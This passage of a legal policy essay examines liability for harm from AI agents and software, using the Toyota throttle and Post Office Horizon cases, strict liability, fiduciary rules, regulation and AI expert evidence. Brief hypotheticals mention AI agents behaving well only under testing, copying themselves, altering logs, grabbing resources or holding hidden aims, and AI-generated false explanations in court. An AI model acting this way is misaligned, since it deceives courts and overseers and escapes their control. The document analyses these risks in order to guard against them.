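Shifting the burden draws out information only if the defendant has some. Take the 199 accidents in the earlier example, of which 99 involved no carelessness. If 80 percent of the careful defendants can prove that they were careful, about 20 of them are left without proof, along with the 100 careless defendants. The chance that a defendant without proof was careless then rises from 50 to about 83 percent. If none of the careful defendants can prove that they were careful, the chance stays at 50 percent.

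A developer that does not understand its own agent is in the second position. If a court holds the developer liable whenever it cannot explain an accident, the rule becomes strict liability in practice, as it did for the staff in *Ybarra*. That may be a good outcome, since the case for strict liability doesn't depend on whether the developer can explain the accident. But a court that wants strict liability could adopt it openly, without an expensive trial over whether the developer took reasonable care.

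Developers can usually provide evidence besides an explanation of the model's behavior, though. They hold the model itself and often the logs, test results and earlier complaints. A burden of proof that pushes them to save everything needed to rerun the agent would do some good even if nobody ever understands the model.

False explanations are a greater danger. Suppose 60 of the 100 careless defendants can use a capable AI system to produce a convincing but false account of the care they took. About 139 defendants would then escape liability by explaining themselves, and 43 percent of them would have been careless. A court that cannot tell true explanations from false ones would do better to give weight only to evidence it can test.

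The EU's defense for undiscoverable defects could also undo the shift in the burden of proof. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect, whatever the company itself knew. Human knowledge might often be insufficient to reveal defects in an agent more capable than any human expert. The defense would be much harder to use if courts also considered what other AI systems could have found by testing the agent.

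### Whether manufacturers become insurers

Businesses object that liability of this kind makes manufacturers pay for other people's mistakes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade associations joined, makes this argument in support of Tesla in the *Benavides* appeal. It argues that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could have made cars stop for no reason and be hit from behind. The groups expect companies to abandon useful safety features if the verdict stands.

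This objection is stronger when a careful company cannot rebut a presumption than it is in *Benavides*, where the jurors heard evidence of specific faults and blamed the driver for two-thirds of the harm. Suppose a driver-assistance system prevents ten deaths for each one it causes. A manufacturer that pays for every death the system causes and earns nothing for those it prevents may withdraw it, unless buyers will pay enough for the extra safety.

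*Ybarra* raises a different objection, that a nurse should not have to pay damages just because a surgeon stays silent. The same problem could arise when one company trains an agent, another deploys it and a third supplies its tools. Under the EU directive, each company liable for the same damage can owe the victim the full amount and then try to recover a share from the others. This seems less harsh for companies than it was for the nurses, because companies can agree in advance who will keep which logs and who will pay if any are missing.

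## Software on trial: Toyota's throttle and the Post Office's Horizon system

The Tesla in *Benavides* recorded what happened before its crash, but the plaintiffs had difficulty getting the file. Toyota's engine computers kept no record of their own software failures, so drivers who blamed those failures for a crash had no such file to request. In England, the Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, kept many records, but some were false, and courts convicted hundreds of people in cases that relied on them.

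### Complaints, recalls and the NASA study

In most modern cars, the accelerator pedal sends a signal to a computer, which opens the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. After Toyota adopted this system, some drivers complained that their cars had accelerated on their own. In *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices, & Products* (2013), the federal judge James Selna cites an internal search of Toyota's customer complaints that produced about 60,000 results, apparently over six years. The executive who described the search thought most of the results concerned an unrelated problem with the Camry.

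In August 2009, a Lexus made by Toyota went out of control near San Diego, and all four people in it died. Investigators blamed a floor mat from another model, which had trapped the accelerator. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019), Toyota recalled nearly 8 million vehicles in 2009 and 2010 because mats could trap the pedals or the pedals themselves could stick. The company also paid $48.8 million in penalties after investigations into whether it had acted promptly.

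Both faults were mechanical, so Congress asked whether the electronics could be to blame as well. The vehicle safety regulator brought in NASA engineers for a ten-month study. They analyzed more than 280,000 lines of code and helped expose cars to electromagnetic radiation. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic flaw capable of causing dangerous high-speed acceleration, but added that the lack of proof did not mean it could not happen. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood left out that qualification when he announced that "the verdict is in" and that there was no electronic cause.

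Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who testified against Toyota, notes in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014) that NASA's study did not analyze the software on a second chip that monitored the main one. NASA also credited the 2005 Camry with memory that corrects its own errors, apparently because Toyota had said so, but the car had no such memory.

### How one bit could hold the throttle open

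In September 2007, Jean Bookout, who was 76, left an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Camry, sped down the exit ramp and hit an embankment. She was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Neither recall covered that model year. According to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013), the car had no black box to show which pedal she had pressed. Toyota argued that she had pressed the accelerator by mistake.

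Michael Barr and three colleagues spent about 18 months examining Toyota's code in a secure room in Maryland. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides Barr showed the jury, describes the plaintiffs' theory.

1. The main chip runs 24 small programs, called tasks. One of them, which the court papers call Task X, calculates how far to open the throttle and also runs most of the failsafes.
2. The operating system stores a single bit, a 1 or a 0, that keeps each task running. If a software bug or stray radiation flips the bit for Task X, the task stops.
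3. Another task keeps driving the throttle motor according to the last command, so the accelerator pedal no longer has any effect.
4. The failsafes inside Task X stop with it, and the timer that should restart crashed software doesn't notice.
5. The monitoring chip can still cut the engine's power, but only after the brake signal changes. A driver who was already touching the brake when the task stopped has to lift her foot off it completely, which few people would do in a runaway car.

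Another of the plaintiffs' experts tested a Camry with a set speed of 68 miles an hour. After Task X stopped, the car accelerated past 90, and no failsafe acted for 30 seconds.

Barr could not say with certainty which defect had caused the crash. Each of the 24 tasks can be running or stopped, so there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations to test, without counting what the car was doing at the time. Restarting the car also erased any evidence. He still thought that Task X had more likely than not caused the crash by stopping, because inspections had found no mechanical fault or trapped pedal and a witness had described the driver using the brakes.

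### An unsafe design without an identified bug

Koopman, who had not seen the source code, testified that the design was unsafe regardless of any bugs it contained. The Camry had two accelerator sensors so that the computer could notice if one was wrong, but both signals passed through the same part of the same chip. A fault there could produce two matching wrong readings. Engineers call this a single point of failure. The consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2013) quotes Koopman's testimony that a system with one is "by definition unsafe", however many failsafes it has.

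He also criticized how Toyota developed the software. Toyota had no formal specifications and no system for tracking bugs, and its engineers reviewed only some of the code, informally. Road tests could not make up for this, because rare faults appear only in a large fleet. Koopman estimates that the 430,000 or so Camrys built in a year are driven for about 157 million hours annually. If one chip in each of those cars had 0.2 dangerous hardware faults per million hours, a rate taken from general research on chips, the fleet would have about 31 such faults a year. Failsafes would catch some of them, so this is not an estimate of crashes.

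A judge can understand the point about shared wiring without reading code, much as the judges in *Marchand* could see that an ice cream company's board never discussed food safety. But even if a car's throttle is badly designed, the car may have crashed because its driver pressed the wrong pedal.

### Verdicts and settlements

On October 24, 2013, the jury in *Bookout* found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. Schmitz reports in *Jury Finds 'Reckless Disregard' in Toyota Unintended-Acceleration Death* that the jury also found the company had shown "reckless disregard". That finding allowed the jury to consider punitive damages, but Toyota settled first.

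Two weeks earlier, a Los Angeles jury had found Toyota not liable for the death of Noriko Uno. Her 2006 Camry hit a telephone pole and a tree after another vehicle struck it. According to Schmitz's *Jury Finds Toyota Not Liable in Camry Driver's Death*, her family claimed she died because the car lacked a brake override, which cuts the engine's power when a driver presses both pedals. The jurors did not have to decide whether Toyota's code could open the throttle by itself, so the two verdicts are compatible.

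Toyota's largest payments reveal little about the software either. In December 2012 it agreed to pay $1.6 billion to settle owners' claims for financial losses, without admitting a defect. In March 2014 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion to resolve a criminal investigation into whether it had misled the public, but that case concerned only floor mats and sticking pedals. By that summer, hundreds of other cases were awaiting settlement. According to Koopman, *Bookout* was the only case about the throttle software's safety that had gone to trial.

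### Judge Selna and the untraceable defect

Earlier in October 2013, Selna ruled on a similar claim in the St. John case. Ida Starr St. John had stopped at a stop sign outside a school in April 2009. She testified that when she took her foot off the brake, her Camry "just went wild". It crossed the school grounds, hit a tree and struck a brick column at the gym.

Toyota asked Selna to exclude all or part of the testimony of 13 experts under the *Daubert* test. He acknowledged that no single expert could show that an identified defect had caused the crash. He let the software experts explain how tasks can die and how failsafes can miss it, but barred them from testifying that this had caused the crash. He also excluded a more precise theory, about a bug that could move the throttle from idle to wide open, because the experts could have tested it and had not. Barr could not tell the jury about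 Task X in particular, because its death would freeze the throttle and St. John's car had been standing still.

Selna still sent the design claim to a jury. Georgia courts already let plaintiffs prove manufacturing defects with circumstantial evidence when the defect destroys its own evidence, as when a tire bursts. Selna extended this rule to design defects, reasoning that the state's courts would not require anyone to "trace the untraceable". Jurors could believe that St. John never pressed the accelerator and infer that the car had malfunctioned. This is close to the malfunction doctrine, except that the parties disputed whether any malfunction had happened.

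Under the ruling, jurors would decide whether a witness was mistaken, which seems an ordinary question, instead of a question about memory corruption that they could not answer. The ruling also kept Toyota from benefiting from the missing records. Selna noted that if the Camry had tracked its own failures, the absence of a recorded failure would have supported the company.

But jurors may find it harder than it seems to decide whether a driver was mistaken about the pedals. A driver who presses the wrong pedal usually believes it is the brake, and presses harder when the car fails to slow. She will honestly testify that the brakes didn't work, just as she would after a real software failure. A 1989 government-commissioned study and later research had found no link between vehicle defects and sudden acceleration, although one of St. John's experts, a former lawyer for the regulator, thought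 investigators relied on that work too heavily. (Selna excluded his opinion.)

The treatment of the experts also creates an odd incentive to offer vague theories, since those survived because nobody could test them, while a specific, testable theory failed because nobody had tested it. Jurors could also infer a cause that the software experts had too little evidence to name. Toyota cited a federal decision in Georgia that had rejected such a result, but Selna concluded that Georgia's state courts would not follow it. Federal trials went on hold after *Bookout* while Toyota negotiated settlements.

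### The dispute over the Bookout theory

In *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict* (2017), David Cummings, a software engineer whose firm had also worked for carmakers, argues that Barr's theory fails technically and that the jury reached the wrong verdict. His argument depends on where Bookout's foot was when Task X supposedly died.

- If she was pressing the accelerator, her later move to the brake would have triggered the monitoring chip, which would have returned the throttle to idle in about a fifth of a second.
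- If she was pressing the brake, she had already released the accelerator, and Task X would have closed the throttle before it died.
- If she was pressing neither pedal, the throttle would also have been at idle unless the task died within a very short interval.

Bookout had braked for the exit and slowed successfully, so the second case seems the most relevant. A possible answer in Barr's slides is that one burst of memory corruption could both kill the task and overwrite the throttle command, which could open the throttle from idle. But the corruption would have to hit two particular places in memory, and Barr had no evidence that it had done so in Bookout's car.

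Cummings also objects to the criticism of Toyota's code. Koopman had told the jury that the ideal number of global variables, which any part of a program can change, is zero, and that Toyota's roughly 10,000 in a million lines were a sign of danger. Cummings counted 68 in 8,552 lines of a project Koopman had led, a rate of about 8,000 per million. This shows that the jury heard an unrealistic standard, but Koopman's project was university research and didn't control a car's throttle.

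Koopman published a rebuttal that December. In his 2014 lecture, he had argued that the potential to command an open throttle matters for safety even if nobody finds a bug that does so. That argument supports his claim about the design but doesn't establish what caused this crash.

Other safety engineers took his side. Squair (2017), in *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case*, complains that Cummings effectively demands proof beyond reasonable doubt, when a civil plaintiff need only show that a claim is more likely true than not. He adds that Toyota had every chance to challenge the theory at trial. Ladkin, in *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, is more cautious. He finds Barr's scenario consistent with the crash and plausible as a possible cause, and doubts that anyone can do better given what is unknown.

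Nobody knows what caused the crash. Bookout's Camry left about 150 feet of skid marks, which the plaintiffs took as a sign that she was braking against an open throttle. Toyota's lawyer suggested that she had pumped the accelerator by mistake and then braked too late, which could also leave marks. As with res ipsa loquitur, the answer depends partly on how common each cause is. If pedal errors cause 20 times as many such crashes as software faults (an invented ratio), the evidence would have to favor software by more than 20 to 1 to make it the more likely cause. The real ratio is unknown, and rerunning the code cannot help when no one knows which bit flipped, if any did.

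### The presumption that computers work

In 1999, the state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, a system built by a Fujitsu subsidiary. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of its branches, and the Post Office made them repay shortfalls in their accounts. If they could not explain a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted them itself, as English law allows. Courts across the UK convicted more than 900 people in cases that used Horizon data.

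Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, an official body that recommends legal reforms, had found this requirement burdensome and ineffective, and Parliament repealed it. Courts went back to an older rule, under which they presume a machine was working unless someone produces evidence that it was not. If the defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove the machine was reliable. But sub-postmasters saw only their own terminals, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults elsewhere.

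Seema Misra's case shows how little the right to challenge the computer evidence protected defendants. She was accused of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. Her expert suspected Horizon but could not get much of the data he wanted, and judges refused to stop the case. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. Shortly before the trial in 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug in a newer version of Horizon that affected about 60 branches, and had warned in their notes that it could affect court cases. The defense did not learn of this. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

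Even a computer that is nearly always right can be wrong in most of the cases that reach court. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts, and Horizon creates a false shortfall in one account in 1,000. That makes 120 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 80, 60 percent of the shortfalls are false, even though 99.9 percent of the accounts contain no computer error. Prosecutors see only the branches with shortfalls, so a jury can infer little about a particular case from the system's general reliability.

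The presumption was only one cause of the convictions. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, often to avoid a theft charge and prison. The Post Office also repeatedly failed in its duty to disclose evidence that could help defendants.

### Bates v Post Office and the 2024 Act

Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, led 555 claimants in a civil suit funded by a company that finances lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. The Post Office resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors, but the claimants' lawyers eventually obtained thousands of its entries. Experts for both sides examined the entries, and a former Fujitsu engineer testified about how staff had fixed faults.

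In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". One judge, without a jury, was able to evaluate a large and complicated computer system with the help of months of hearings, two experts and the developer's own error records.

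The Post Office settled for £57.75 million just before the judgment. Lawyers and the funder took most of it, leaving about £12 million, or roughly £20,000 per claimant.

The ruling did not overturn any convictions. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them, mainly because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly and disclose its problems. Other appeals followed slowly, and a television drama in January 2024 made the delay a national scandal. That May, Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once. Reviewing each case would have taken years, so the government accepted that the Act would clear some guilty people. Scotland passed its own law.

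Reform of the presumption has been slower. A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Ladkin, proposed that anyone relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known errors and how its operator manages them. If the disclosure cast doubt on the record, that party would have to prove that the errors did not affect it. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the rule. The consultation closed that April and did not itself change the law.

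### Code, money, numbers and time

| | Toyota | Post Office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the system | Engineers read the code for about 18 months | Defendants saw little until *Bates* opened the error log |
| Money for experts | Lawyers could spread costs over hundreds of claims | Most defendants had little before a funder backed 555 claimants |
| Similar cases | One judge handled many of the federal suits | Courts heard more than 900 criminal cases mostly one at a time |
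| Time to the truth | Six years from the *Bookout* crash to a verdict, with the cause still unknown | About 20 years from Horizon's introduction to *Bates* |

The Toyota plaintiffs had far better access to the software than the Horizon subpostmasters did, yet they learned less about what had happened to them. Horizon's bugs recurred and engineers recorded them, whereas the fault that Barr suspected would have disappeared when the driver restarted the car. A court trying to explain a past event may therefore find a good record of errors more useful than the source code.

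Money and the number of cases considered together mattered in both disputes. A lone defendant could rarely afford to investigate Horizon. Lee Castleton represented himself in a civil case over about £26,000, lost in 2007, and was ordered to pay costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him. Many sub-postmasters also recall the Post Office telling them that nobody else had such problems. If a bug affects 60 branches and a different court hears each case, each court sees what looks like one dishonest person, even though the bug would be apparent to anyone who saw all the cases together.

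The same would apply to an AI agent that thousands of businesses use. Its errors would probably recur, so they should be easier to discover than a single flipped bit, but only if someone outside the developer can collect the cases. Private settlements could prevent that. If a business used an agent's own logs to accuse an employee of theft, a presumption that the agent worked properly would put the employee in Misra's position.

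## Liability rules that do not require judging the decision

In the Toyota and Horizon cases, courts had to work out what software had done and why. Some legal rules require them to know much less. A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the windows it breaks, however carefully it placed the charge. A trustee who makes an unauthorized profit from the trust must hand it over, even if the deal was a good one. If courts can impose liability without evaluating the decision, they might be able to discipline an agent they do not understand.

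### What strict liability spares the court

Shavell's survey of accident law compares strict liability with negligence. Suppose a company spends x on care, and the probability p(x) of an accident causing harm h falls as x rises. The best level of care minimizes the total cost to society:

x + p(x)·h

Shavell points out that under strict liability, the court needs only to observe the harm. The company bears the cost of both its precautions and the harm, so it looks for the best level of care itself, using everything it knows. It also has a reason to take precautions that no court could observe.

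Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that strict liability affects how often people do risky things as well as how carefully they do them. Suppose a company uses an AI agent for tasks where taking care costs 3 per task and still leaves a 2 percent chance of a harm of 100. Under a perfectly applied negligence rule, a careful company pays only the 3, so it uses the agent for every task worth more than that. Under strict liability, it also pays for the harm, which brings its average cost to 5, so it drops the tasks worth between 3 and 5. Those tasks cost society more than they are worth. This effect matters for an AI agent that handles millions of tasks.

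Lawyers call several rules strict, but under most of them a court still has to judge somebody's work.

| Rule | What the court still has to judge |
| --- | --- |
| Abnormally dangerous activities | Whether the activity belongs in this category |
| Manufacturing defects | Whether the item departed from its design |
| Design defects, in most US states | Whether a safer design was reasonable |
| Employers' liability | Whether the employee was careless |

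Every copy of an AI model is the same, so a bad decision will usually be traced to the design, and engineers will have to testify about alternative designs. This would matter under the AI LEAD Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, because it would treat AI systems as products.

An employer pays for harm caused by an employee's carelessness even if it hired and supervised him well, but the victim first has to prove that the employee was careless. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would similarly make developers pay for some injuries to people who weren't using the AI, however careful the developers had been, but only if a court found that the AI's conduct would have been negligent or intentionally wrongful in a human.

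Only strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities really avoids the question of whether the defendant took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Courts generally require such an activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues that requiring the activity to be uncommon is a mistake. If courts keep this requirement, AI agents could be subject to strict liability while they are rare but not once everyone uses them.

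### What a victim still has to prove

Strict liability removes the fourth of the five steps in a successful suit, so the plaintiff does not have to persuade the court that the defendant's conduct fell short of the required standard. It also reduces the evidence needed at the third step. The plaintiff still has to notice the harm, trace it to the defendant, prove causation and collect the money.

Strict liability adds little incentive to take care when few victims sue. If only 3 percent of injuries lead to claims, as in the malpractice figures, it would raise the incentive to take a precaution worth 8 from 0.20 to just 0.24. More victims might sue if they didn't have to prove negligence, and Shavell expects strict liability to produce more cases at a lower cost per case. If 30 percent of victims claimed, the incentive would rise to 2.4.

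Strict liability also works badly when identifying the harm requires knowing what a better decision would have achieved. A court can recognize a window broken by blasting as damage without judging the blaster's decisions. But suppose that 300 of every 1,000 patients with some disease die under ordinary treatment and 200 die when an AI agent chooses the treatment. Charging the developer for all 200 deaths would penalize an improvement. Charging it only for the deaths that a better choice would have prevented requires the court to know what that choice was. Strict liability therefore suits an agent that crashes a truck into a stranger's house much better than one that gives medical or investment advice.

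### Taking away the profit

The duty of loyalty also lets courts impose liability without the expertise to judge a decision. In *Keech v. Sanford* (1726), an English trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, partly because a child could not be bound by the contract, so the trustee took a new lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor did not find fraud, but he ordered the trustee to transfer the lease to the child and pay over the profits. He admitted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind" who could not have the lease. But he reasoned that if trustees could keep leases that landlords would not renew for children, few leases would be renewed for children.

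In *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), the House of Lords went further and held fiduciaries liable even though they had helped the trust. A family trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a struggling textile company. Thomas Boardman, the trust's solicitor, thought the only solution was to buy control. One of the trustees, an accountant, testified that he would not have considered buying the shares for the trust "under any circumstances". Boardman and one of the beneficiaries bought most of the other shares themselves and made the company profitable, which also raised the value of the trust's shares. The beneficiary's brother sued for his share of their profits and won by three votes to two.

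Rules that do not require judging the decision suit a court that cannot tell good deals from bad ones. Suppose that 60 percent of a certain kind of conflicted deal gain the beneficiary 10 each, and the other 40 percent lose 30 each. Allowing them all loses the beneficiary 6 per deal on average, while banning them all loses nothing. If the court could sort them perfectly, the beneficiary would gain an average of 6 per deal, which a ban gives up. Somebody still has to estimate whether this kind of deal is harmful on average, but only once, and not during a lawsuit.

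Langbein (2005) argues in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* that the drawbacks of the strict rule against trustee conflicts of interest are now too great. Courts adopted the rule about two centuries ago, when the English equity courts were very poor at finding facts and a dishonest trustee could easily hide what he had done. Procedure and record-keeping have since improved. Many conflicts are also harmless or useful. A dentist who recommends a gold crown profits from fitting it, but few patients would want to see a second dentist for every repair. Langbein would let a trustee defend a conflicted deal by proving that it was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest.

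That reform makes sense for human trustees, but his history supports the old rule for superior agents. An agent that can outargue everyone in the courtroom could convince the court that almost any deal was prudent, leaving the court in the same position as the old equity judges.

English judges have kept the rule strict. In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025), three men had taken a business opportunity that belonged to the companies they worked for, and they had to surrender profits that the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) puts at $134 million. They asked the UK Supreme Court to let fiduciaries keep profits they could have made without breaching their duties. All seven justices refused. Lord Briggs thought the certainty of losing the profit was the main deterrent to disloyalty. He added that courts can soften the rule by letting fiduciaries keep something for their work and skill.

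In a comment on the judgment, the Oxford law professor Robert Stevens asks what the rule should be if fiduciaries behaved the same with or without it. An AI agent might be such a fiduciary, since it may not care about money. But Lord Briggs also held that the profit belongs to the principal from the moment the fiduciary makes it, and that reason applies whether or not the rule deters anyone.

A similar rule could forbid an AI developer to take payments from sellers that its shopping agent recommends, unless the customer knowingly agrees, and require it to hand over any payments it takes in breach of the rule. A court would need the payment records but would not have to decide which product was best.

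For the agent itself, the rule could cover acts that would be useful for almost any aim of its own, such as copying itself, altering its logs, or acquiring more money or computing power than the task needs. A court could often recognize these acts without judging the agent's work, though the parties would argue about how much the task needed. The rule would slow some legitimate work. It would also miss a bias from training that brings nobody a payment, and a capable agent might find a way to benefit that nobody had thought to forbid.

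### Approval before release

Governments can also license developers or require tests before any harm occurs. Shavell's 1984 article compares liability with regulation on four grounds, and greater capability seems to affect each.

| Factor | Favors liability when | Likely effect of more capable agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more than the regulator | Neither may understand the agent, but the company can test it more easily |
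| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | The largest possible harm exceeds any company's assets |
| Chance of escaping suit | Victims can identify who harmed them | The agent may leave less evidence, unless the law requires reliable logs |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, since only accidents lead to suits | One set of tests can cover a model that millions of people use |

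The second factor clearly favors more regulation as agents improve, and the last two probably do. The first is less certain, because a developer that does not understand its agent has lost part of the advantage that made liability attractive, but the regulator understands the agent no better.

Officials who approve AI agents would face the expertise gap too, but they could avoid some of it by judging results instead of reasoning. Drug regulators can approve a medicine without knowing how it works if trials show that it is safe and effective enough. Testing an agent this way takes many runs. To be 95 percent confident that a disaster happens in fewer than one task in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a disaster. For one in 10 million, the tester needs about 30 million. Unlike a drug, an AI agent might also recognize the trial and behave better than it would after approval.

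California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure rather than approval. Large developers of the most advanced AI models must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A court can easily tell whether a company published a plan, but the law mostly leaves open whether the plan was any good, which is harder to judge.

Using a formal model of the choice, Shavell found that combining liability and regulation is generally best. People in the AI debate disagree about which should be the main tool. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see lawsuits mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil wants liability at the center because it makes developers bear the risks they create for others. Based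 on the table, his argument appears strongest for accidents that a company can afford to pay for.

### Harm too large to pay for

A company cannot pay more in damages than its assets are worth. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and lowers the chance of a harm of 100 from 10 to 2 percent. Under strict liability, a company takes the precaution only if its assets are at least 62.5, because 8 percent of 62.5 is 5. Under a negligence rule that courts applied without error, assets of 50 would be enough, because a careful company would owe no damages and 10 percent of 50 is 5. As a company's assets shrink, strict liability therefore stops motivating the precaution before negligence does, though few courts could apply negligence that accurately to an agent they did not understand.

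Lawmakers could require insurance. Shavell warns that this helps only if insurers can observe a company's precautions and set premiums accordingly, since otherwise insurance further weakens the incentive to take them. Insurers have their own money at stake, and an article from the Cato Institute argues that they can do better than government agencies, which regulated companies often outpace. But insurers would also have to assess an agent they may not understand, with no past catastrophes to learn from.

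In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which nobody, including insurers, could pay compensation. Weil proposes adding punitive damages for smaller accidents that came close to something worse. Suppose a company's methods create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $100 million a year. If the same weakness causes ten small accidents a year, a court could add $10 million to the damages for each.

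This proposal addresses the problem of size, but it brings back the expertise gap because the court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. A tenfold error in that estimate would change the award tenfold. US law also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and if each small accident did $500,000 of damage, the punitive damages under this proposal would be 20 times the compensation.

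Weil also sees a danger that companies might eliminate the small accidents that lead to punitive damages without doing much about the catastrophic risk, which would remove the warnings those accidents provide. Weil would therefore allow these damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the catastrophic risk, and the court would have to judge that extent too.

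### Harm too small to notice

An agent that overcharges 10 million customers by $2 each does $20 million of harm, but no customer will sue over $2, and most will never notice. Strict liability doesn't help, because someone still has to sue. Taking away profits could work better than compensation, since the losses are spread over 10 million people but the gain is in one company's accounts. Somebody would still need the authority to inspect those accounts, and this remedy wouldn't apply to errors that produced no profit.

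### Whether strict liability would stop useful AI

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts' mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages companies from entering a market or trying something new. Strict liability removes one source of unpredictability, since the court no longer decides whether the company was careful. But it also makes careful companies pay for harm, which matters if most of a product's benefits go to other people. Suppose an agent produces an expected harm of 20 and benefits of 100, of which its developer earns 10. Society gains 80, but a developer that pays for all the harm loses 10 and will not release the agent.

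Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose that the government set safety standards in advance and that compliance reduce or in some cases remove liability. The RISE Act, a US Senate bill of June 2025, is a weaker version. It would protect developers from many lawsuits over AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers publish certain information about their models. The professional would remain responsible for judging the AI's advice. If the AI is more capable than the professional, this shifts liability to someone who can do less about the risk.

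### Reaching the company but not the agent

Many laws depend on what someone intended, so they are hard to apply to AI agents if those agents have no intentions in the human sense. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose holding the people and companies behind an AI system to objective standards instead. A company could then not escape liability by arguing that its software had no intent to harm. But the usual objective standard is reasonable care, so a court would often still have to decide how careful the company was.

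*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes letting courts treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, citing experiments in which agents persisted in pursuing goals. Courts would still attribute the conduct to people and companies, and the AI would not become a legal person. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

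These rules work only if there is a defendant. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, who can be found, questioned and replaced under the law. Some AI agents may have no identifiable human in that role. Requiring someone to register and insure an agent before it can open a bank account or rent computing power would help, although an agent could still use an account in someone else's name.

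Even with a solvent company to sue, damages affect the agent only through what the company does in response. *Liability for Robots* accepts that robots are insensitive to the threat of liability but sees no need for a legal revolution, since the law can give the incentives to people. This works for an employer because it can train, restrict or dismiss its staff. A developer has similar options only as long as it can control the agent. If the agent has acquired aims that its developer doesn't know about, a large expected penalty gives the developer a reason to look for them but not a way to find them. Court orders have the same weakness. Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, note that ordering a robot not to do something will often be difficult, and that ordering it to do something may be even harder.

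*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey the law in the first place. Flat prohibitions would help with this too, because a developer can test fairly directly whether an agent refuses to copy itself or alter its logs, but testing whether it takes reasonable care requires someone who knows what reasonable care is.

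## AI expert witnesses and AI-assisted courts

A court that cannot evaluate an AI agent's work could use a second AI system to testify as an expert witness, argue for one of the parties or even decide the case. Unlike the toxicologists and technical judges who help courts now, the second system might be as capable as the agent under review. But the court would still need a way to tell whether the second system was right.

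### Proposed Rule 707

Courts already reject human experts who cannot explain the AI tools they used. The papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts rules for the US federal courts, describe Matter of Weber, a New York dispute over a trust. An expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot but could not remember what he had asked it. The court entered the same prompt into Copilot repeatedly and got a different figure each time.

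Rule 702's test for expert testimony does not clearly apply if no expert testifies. A party might offer an AI system's output alone, or through a technician who only ran the system. The law firm Proskauer gives the example of a malpractice suit in which a party offers an AI report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same test to AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it.

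The committee published a draft in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments. The draft applied to all "machine-generated" evidence, not just AI, but exempted the output of simple scientific instruments. A trial lawyers' association warned that it could still cover ordinary surveillance footage and location data. Others expected the cost of technical experts to hurt poorer litigants. The Justice Department thought Rule 702 was already sufficient, and LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* reports that the American Bar Association called the new rule redundant.

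Some critics feared that proposed Rule 707 would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without a human expert. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the rule's text would let in more unreliable testimony. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

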